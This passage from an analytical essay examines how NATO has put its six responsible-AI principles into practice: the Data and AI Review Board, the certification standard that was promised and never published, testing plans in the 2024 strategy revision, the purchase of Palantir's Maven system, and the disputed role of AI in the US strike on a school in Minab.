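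Only 35 of the 85 states present signed at first, compared with about 60 for each of the earlier texts, according to CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. More joined later, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including 24 of NATO's 32 members, Romania among them. The list doesn't separate democracies from autocracies, since it includes Pakistan and Morocco but not the United States, Poland or the three Baltic states.

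These signatures are weak evidence of how any army uses AI, because a government, whether China's or an Ally's, can sign such a text without giving up much.

### Correction as the real difference

Lambrinidis had offered a better answer in July 2021, more than a year before the Prague speech. He acknowledged that democracies had "at times come close to sliding" into repressive uses of technology when they fought terrorism, but he thought they were protected by their ability to argue about it and change course. When a new technology causes harm, the press, the public and civil society raise the alarm, creating a crisis that the government must deal with. Authoritarian states, he said, have "no such checks and balances". Courts are another check, though he didn't name them.

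He also warned the panel against lecturing the dozens of countries that are neither authoritarian nor members of the Western clubs. He said democracies should get their own house in order before trying to win these countries over. Geoană agreed that the Allies have to put "our democratic house in order before going and preaching to the ...". That concession is in tension with his later line about what sets NATO apart, because it means the Allies have to earn that distinction.

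In Lambrinidis's view, the principles are still useful because they give journalists, members of parliament and judges a standard to measure a ministry against. The congressional watchdog could fault Pentagon projects in October 2026 only because the department had written guidelines for responsible AI. A Chinese auditor would be very unlikely to publish the same finding about China's army.

His answer has weak points for military AI. Armed forces keep their targeting software secret, so outsiders can't see what needs correcting. NATO has not even published its full strategy. Lambrinidis also admitted that technology sometimes develops too fast for elected representatives to follow.

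A harder problem is that democratic correction can weaken the principles as well as strengthen them. An elected government issued the Pentagon strategy of January 2026 that left out ethical use, and voters who feel threatened may prefer it. A free press and independent courts make it possible to hold a government to its principles, but they don't stop it from replacing those principles.

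## Putting the principles into practice, and how outside observers judged it

NATO adopted the six principles a year before it had a body to apply them. On 13 October 2022, defence ministers agreed to set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to govern the responsible use of AI and data across the NATO Enterprise. NATO was then piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis. The Board's first task was to write a certification standard, a procedure for checking that a new AI project follows the principles. Work on that standard had not begun 12 days later, when Geoană told the NATO Edge audience that the principles set the alliance apart.

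### How the Review Board works

Each Ally nominates one member of the Board, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO's public summary of the Board's role, the arrangement works like this:

1. The Board writes practical tools for the NATO Enterprise, including the certification standard.
2. People in charge of AI projects in the Enterprise periodically assess their own compliance with the six principles.
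3. Once the Board has issued the standard, the Enterprise must make sure that its projects meet it.
4. The Board shares its tools and lessons with the Allies, which decide for themselves whether to use them.

Self-assessment puts a project's owner, the person who most wants it to succeed, in charge of judging it. There is a case for this, since owners know their systems best and the Board's 32 nominees could hardly inspect every piece of software in NATO's headquarters. But none of the functions NATO lists for the Board lets it stop a project or requires an owner to publish the result.

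The certification standard would be a firmer but still limited check. NATO calls it a "process standard", which normally means that it governs how a team works, not how well the product performs. For the invented launcher-finding tool, it might require the developer to test on realistic traffic and record the results, but it probably wouldn't set a maximum number of false alarms.

The Board also has to avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the fast adoption of AI. A disagreement among Allies helps explain this requirement. Simona Soare, a research fellow at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, described it soon after ministers agreed the strategy, in a blog post quoted by the defence news site Army Technology. She wrote that some Allies were dissatisfied with the "granularity" of the principles, meaning they found them too general. Others thought that too much emphasis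 on norms "risks ceding technological advantage to peer competitors". The Board's instructions give something to both groups, since it must turn the principles into usable standards without needlessly slowing adoption. NATO's summary doesn't explain how to tell a necessary barrier from an unnecessary one, so the two groups can continue the argument inside the Board.

Soare also found the strategy unclear about which NATO and national bodies would do what. NATO partly addressed this by creating the Board and making it the "focal point" for responsible AI. She also wrote that the strategy had no dedicated funding and that some NATO agencies feared losing part of their budgets to it, but these claims are harder to check from outside.

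Everything the Board produces is optional for the Allies' own forces, which hold most of the alliance's weapons. *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described this as a serious obstacle. It argued that each principle needs detailed guidance, but that Allies differ in their ethical views, sense of threat and infrastructure, and that NATO "has no enforcement mechanism for AI standards".

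In December 2021, Van Weel told an American Enterprise Institute webinar that if 30 nations began "shaping industry to adhere by these standards", they would influence how companies develop AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Buyers can enforce a standard that no court will enforce, but they need to have the standard first.

Allies can also hold themselves to account. In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork*, a report by the officers in charge of responsible AI in British defence, which includes a section on moving from policy to practice. NATO doesn't require other allies to publish anything similar.

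### A certification standard due in 2023

The Board started work on the AI certification standard on 7 February 2023. Lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts took part, including representatives of Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave a deadline of the end of 2023. It said the standard would help "industries and institutions across the Alliance" and turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

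On 28 November, with about a month left, van Weel still expected the Board to finish on time, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). The following May, a NATO adviser on data and AI gave a public presentation. The slides, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), list the Board among NATO's milestones and describe its job as producing standards, assessments and toolkits, but they don't mention a finished standard. The public summary of the revised AI strategy that NATO released that July doesn't mention one either, and it doesn't name the Board.

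As of December 2026, NATO does not appear to have published the standard or announced that it was finished, and no project is publicly known to have passed it. This doesn't prove that the Board gave up, because NATO publishes little and its staff may be using a finished version or a draft internally. But an unpublished standard can't do much of what NATO wanted from this one. A start-up can't design a product to meet requirements it hasn't seen, and the public has no reason to trust a check it can't read. Geoană's hope that NATO would set the gold standard for military AI also depended on others being able to copy its standard.

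NATO has not publicly explained the delay. AI changed while the Board was writing, which likely made the work harder. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after ministers created the Board, and Nguyen's slides list technology "outpacing the development of rules and standards" as a challenge.

The missing certification standard leaves an early criticism largely unanswered. A month after the ministers' decision, Kaushik (2021) noted in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a research summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the full strategy was not public, and called its implementation "the sixty-four thousand dollar question". He wanted NATO to explain phrases such as "appropriately understandable", and the standard would have been the natural place to do so.

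He also complained that the strategy did not mention lethal autonomous weapons. NATO did respond to this in its plan for autonomous systems, which ministers approved at the same meeting as the Review Board. NATO affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies fully to such weapons and promised to apply the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI, partly through the Board.

More than two years after the deadline, Kunertova (2026) recommended in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that NATO write a code of conduct requiring companies that develop military AI to meet safety and ethical standards. The Atlantic Council published her report, and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded it. A code for suppliers would cover more than a certification standard would, including rules for civilian engineers in war zones. Still, she would have had less reason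 to recommend one if companies already had NATO's requirements for responsible AI.

### What the 2024 revision changed on testing

NATO could also check AI by testing it. When the strategy came out, Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that it had something the Pentagon's principles lacked, "a plan to verify that the principles are followed". Van Weel, whose plan it was, said that principles "need to be verifiable". He wanted test centres alongside universities, where Allies could check a system against agreed protocols before they bought or built it.

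The revised strategy of July 2024 made this plan firmer. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) compared the two summaries and found the new one "much more detailed and directive" on testing. NATO wrote in 2021 that national test centres "could support" its AI ambitions, but in 2024 it promised parts of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which "will utilize" the test centres affiliated with DIANA. It added that Allied facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an AI application can be used safely and in line with the six principles.

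The phrase "need to be able to" suggests that they could not yet do so reliably in 2024. In the same text, NATO admits it has to improve its understanding of which testers, laboratories and certification services exist. It also plans to develop "a baseline recommendation" of best practices for testing and certifying AI. The Board's own standard had been due six months earlier.

The revised goals are also worded less strictly for responsible use than for adoption. To get more AI into Allied forces, NATO wants "measurable steps" through its defence planning process, in which Allies commit to providing forces and equipment. For responsible use, it wants "a growing range" of standards, templates and tools. An Ally that adopts too little AI could therefore miss a measurable commitment, while NATO could meet the responsible-use goal by adding two templates.

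Newer AI also makes it harder to test a system within defined uses. The revision describes the latest models as "multi-purpose". A developer can test a launcher detector on vehicles, but a general model that both summarises reports and suggests targets needs separate tests for each job, and its users may later give it others.

### NATO's purchase of Maven

The clearest test of the arrangement so far is the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from many military systems and uses AI, including large language models, to help with intelligence, planning and targeting. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) records that NATO's communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The Board's guidance and the duty of self-assessment apply to the system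 because it belongs to NATO, not to an Ally.

The principles also apply to a more dangerous use of AI than NATO began with. Soare had described NATO starting with modest uses, such as logistics, maintenance and office work, and moving to more complex operational ones as political acceptance grew. NATO was buying AI for targeting within three and a half years of adopting the strategy.

NATO bought Maven only six months after stating the requirement, whereas the Board had allowed itself almost eleven months just to write the certification standard. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the Allies agreed to buy it without a competition, and that NATO's military headquarters said nine NATO countries were already using it. Those countries' experience with the product may justify some of the speed.

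NCIA promises in its announcement that commanders can use the system "safely and securely". The announcement does not mention the six principles, the Review Board or any self-assessment, and neither does the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which reported that the system had met all of the command's requirements on 22 June 2026. NATO does not appear to have published a statement on how Maven complies with the principles. The project's owners may have assessed it thoroughly in private, but outsiders can't know whether they did.

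NATO has been more open about other checks. It tested the system during several exercises, and its security accreditation board cleared it for the classified network. The programme's director, Colonel Arnel David of the US Army, said this gave full authority to use Maven "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, adds that Maven meets two NATO technical standards for how security labels are written and attached to data. These checks help protect secrets, but they don't show how often the software is wrong when it flags a vehicle.

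The reliability principle is the hardest to reconcile with how Maven works. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that NATO personnel had built about 50 of their own applications on the platform by mid-2026, and that David expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. The platform can also run AI models from different companies. Each new application is arguably a new use to define and test, and replacing its underlying model is a reason to test it again. David's team had eight people and planned to double in size. NATO has not said publicly who does this testing.

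In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He was looking forward to new uses, not admitting a problem. But Maven was already running at two of NATO's headquarters by then, so NATO can hardly have defined all of its uses in advance.

The team behind Maven has one good example to support its claim that the system strengthens accountability. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, the software can attach that condition to the file and keep the image out of targeting. "You can't even make the mistake anymore," Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the team's AI chief, said in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Christie had this kind of rule in mind in 2020 when he argued that some principles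 are also engineering requirements. The software enforces the owner's conditions, but it can't determine whether the building in a permitted image is a barracks or a clinic.

Some Allies have a different concern about Maven, which is dependence on an American supplier. The Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, AFCEA reported, and France was testing its own command system, whose backers asked whether they should adopt Maven "blindly". None of the six principles deals with this dependence directly, though governability does little good if a company can switch off a system its users need. David replied that NATO owns the data and servers and controls software updates. He blamed the bad publicity on a misinformation campaign and said there was "nothing negative" about the system, though no programme director can know that about software with over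 10,000 users.

NATO has a good reason to keep some details secret. Kunertova recommends hiding the inner workings of sensitive AI so that enemies can't judge what an attack on it would achieve, provided this does not erode accountability inside NATO. An enemy would gain a great deal from learning which decoys fool the software, but very little from learning that someone had completed a self-assessment.

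### American policy and the Minab school strike

The United States also uses Maven, under its own rules, which are currently inconsistent on ethics. The Pentagon strategy of January 2026 left out ethical use, yet the department still offers its project teams a Responsible AI Toolkit, a self-evaluation tied to its ethical principles. The toolkit's web page uses the name Department of War, which the Pentagon adopted in September 2025, so the page has been updated since the Biden administration. In 2024 the Pentagon planned to share such guides with other countries, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*.

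The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* found similarly vague language in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for systems to remain "secure and reliable" but does not define either word. The European Union, by contrast, cited NATO's six principles in a white paper on trustworthy AI for defence, while the United States, NATO's largest member, was paying less attention to its own principles.

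On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The war was not a NATO operation, and NATO's copy of Maven is separate from the American one. AFCEA cites reports that the American system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

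The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The American system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

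The United States promised to follow the six principles, with no exception for wars outside NATO. But the Review Board has no authority over American forces, so nobody at NATO can check whether they comply.

The principles would apply to the case differently depending on what went wrong. If the intelligence was out of date, the software may have worked exactly as designed and passed on an old mistake. The principles mention data sets only in connection with bias, so the main protection would be the legal duty to verify targets. If officers trusted the software too much, the failure would concern the principles of responsibility and governability. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, think this second kind of failure is built into current practice. They argue that a person reviews the AI's output, as the rules require, but that political pressure, opaque systems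 and people's tendency to trust machines repeatedly make the review nominal.

The pace of the first day is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, and planners may have spent months checking some of those targets beforehand. Only the records can show how long anyone looked at the school. Traceability is meant to ensure that such records exist, but it doesn't require governments to publish them.

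Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions and immediate disclosure of the part AI plays in the use of force. Van Weel had argued against keeping AI out of defence in 2021, comparing it to reserving the steam engine for commercial use. He also warned against rules that would leave the Allies unable to stop a swarm of AI-guided drones. His arguments are a reasonable answer to a ban on all military AI, but a weaker one to a pause that covers only targeting, and they don't address the request for disclosure. NATO could publish a summary of Maven's self-assessment, as it did with the AI strategy, without revealing any targets.
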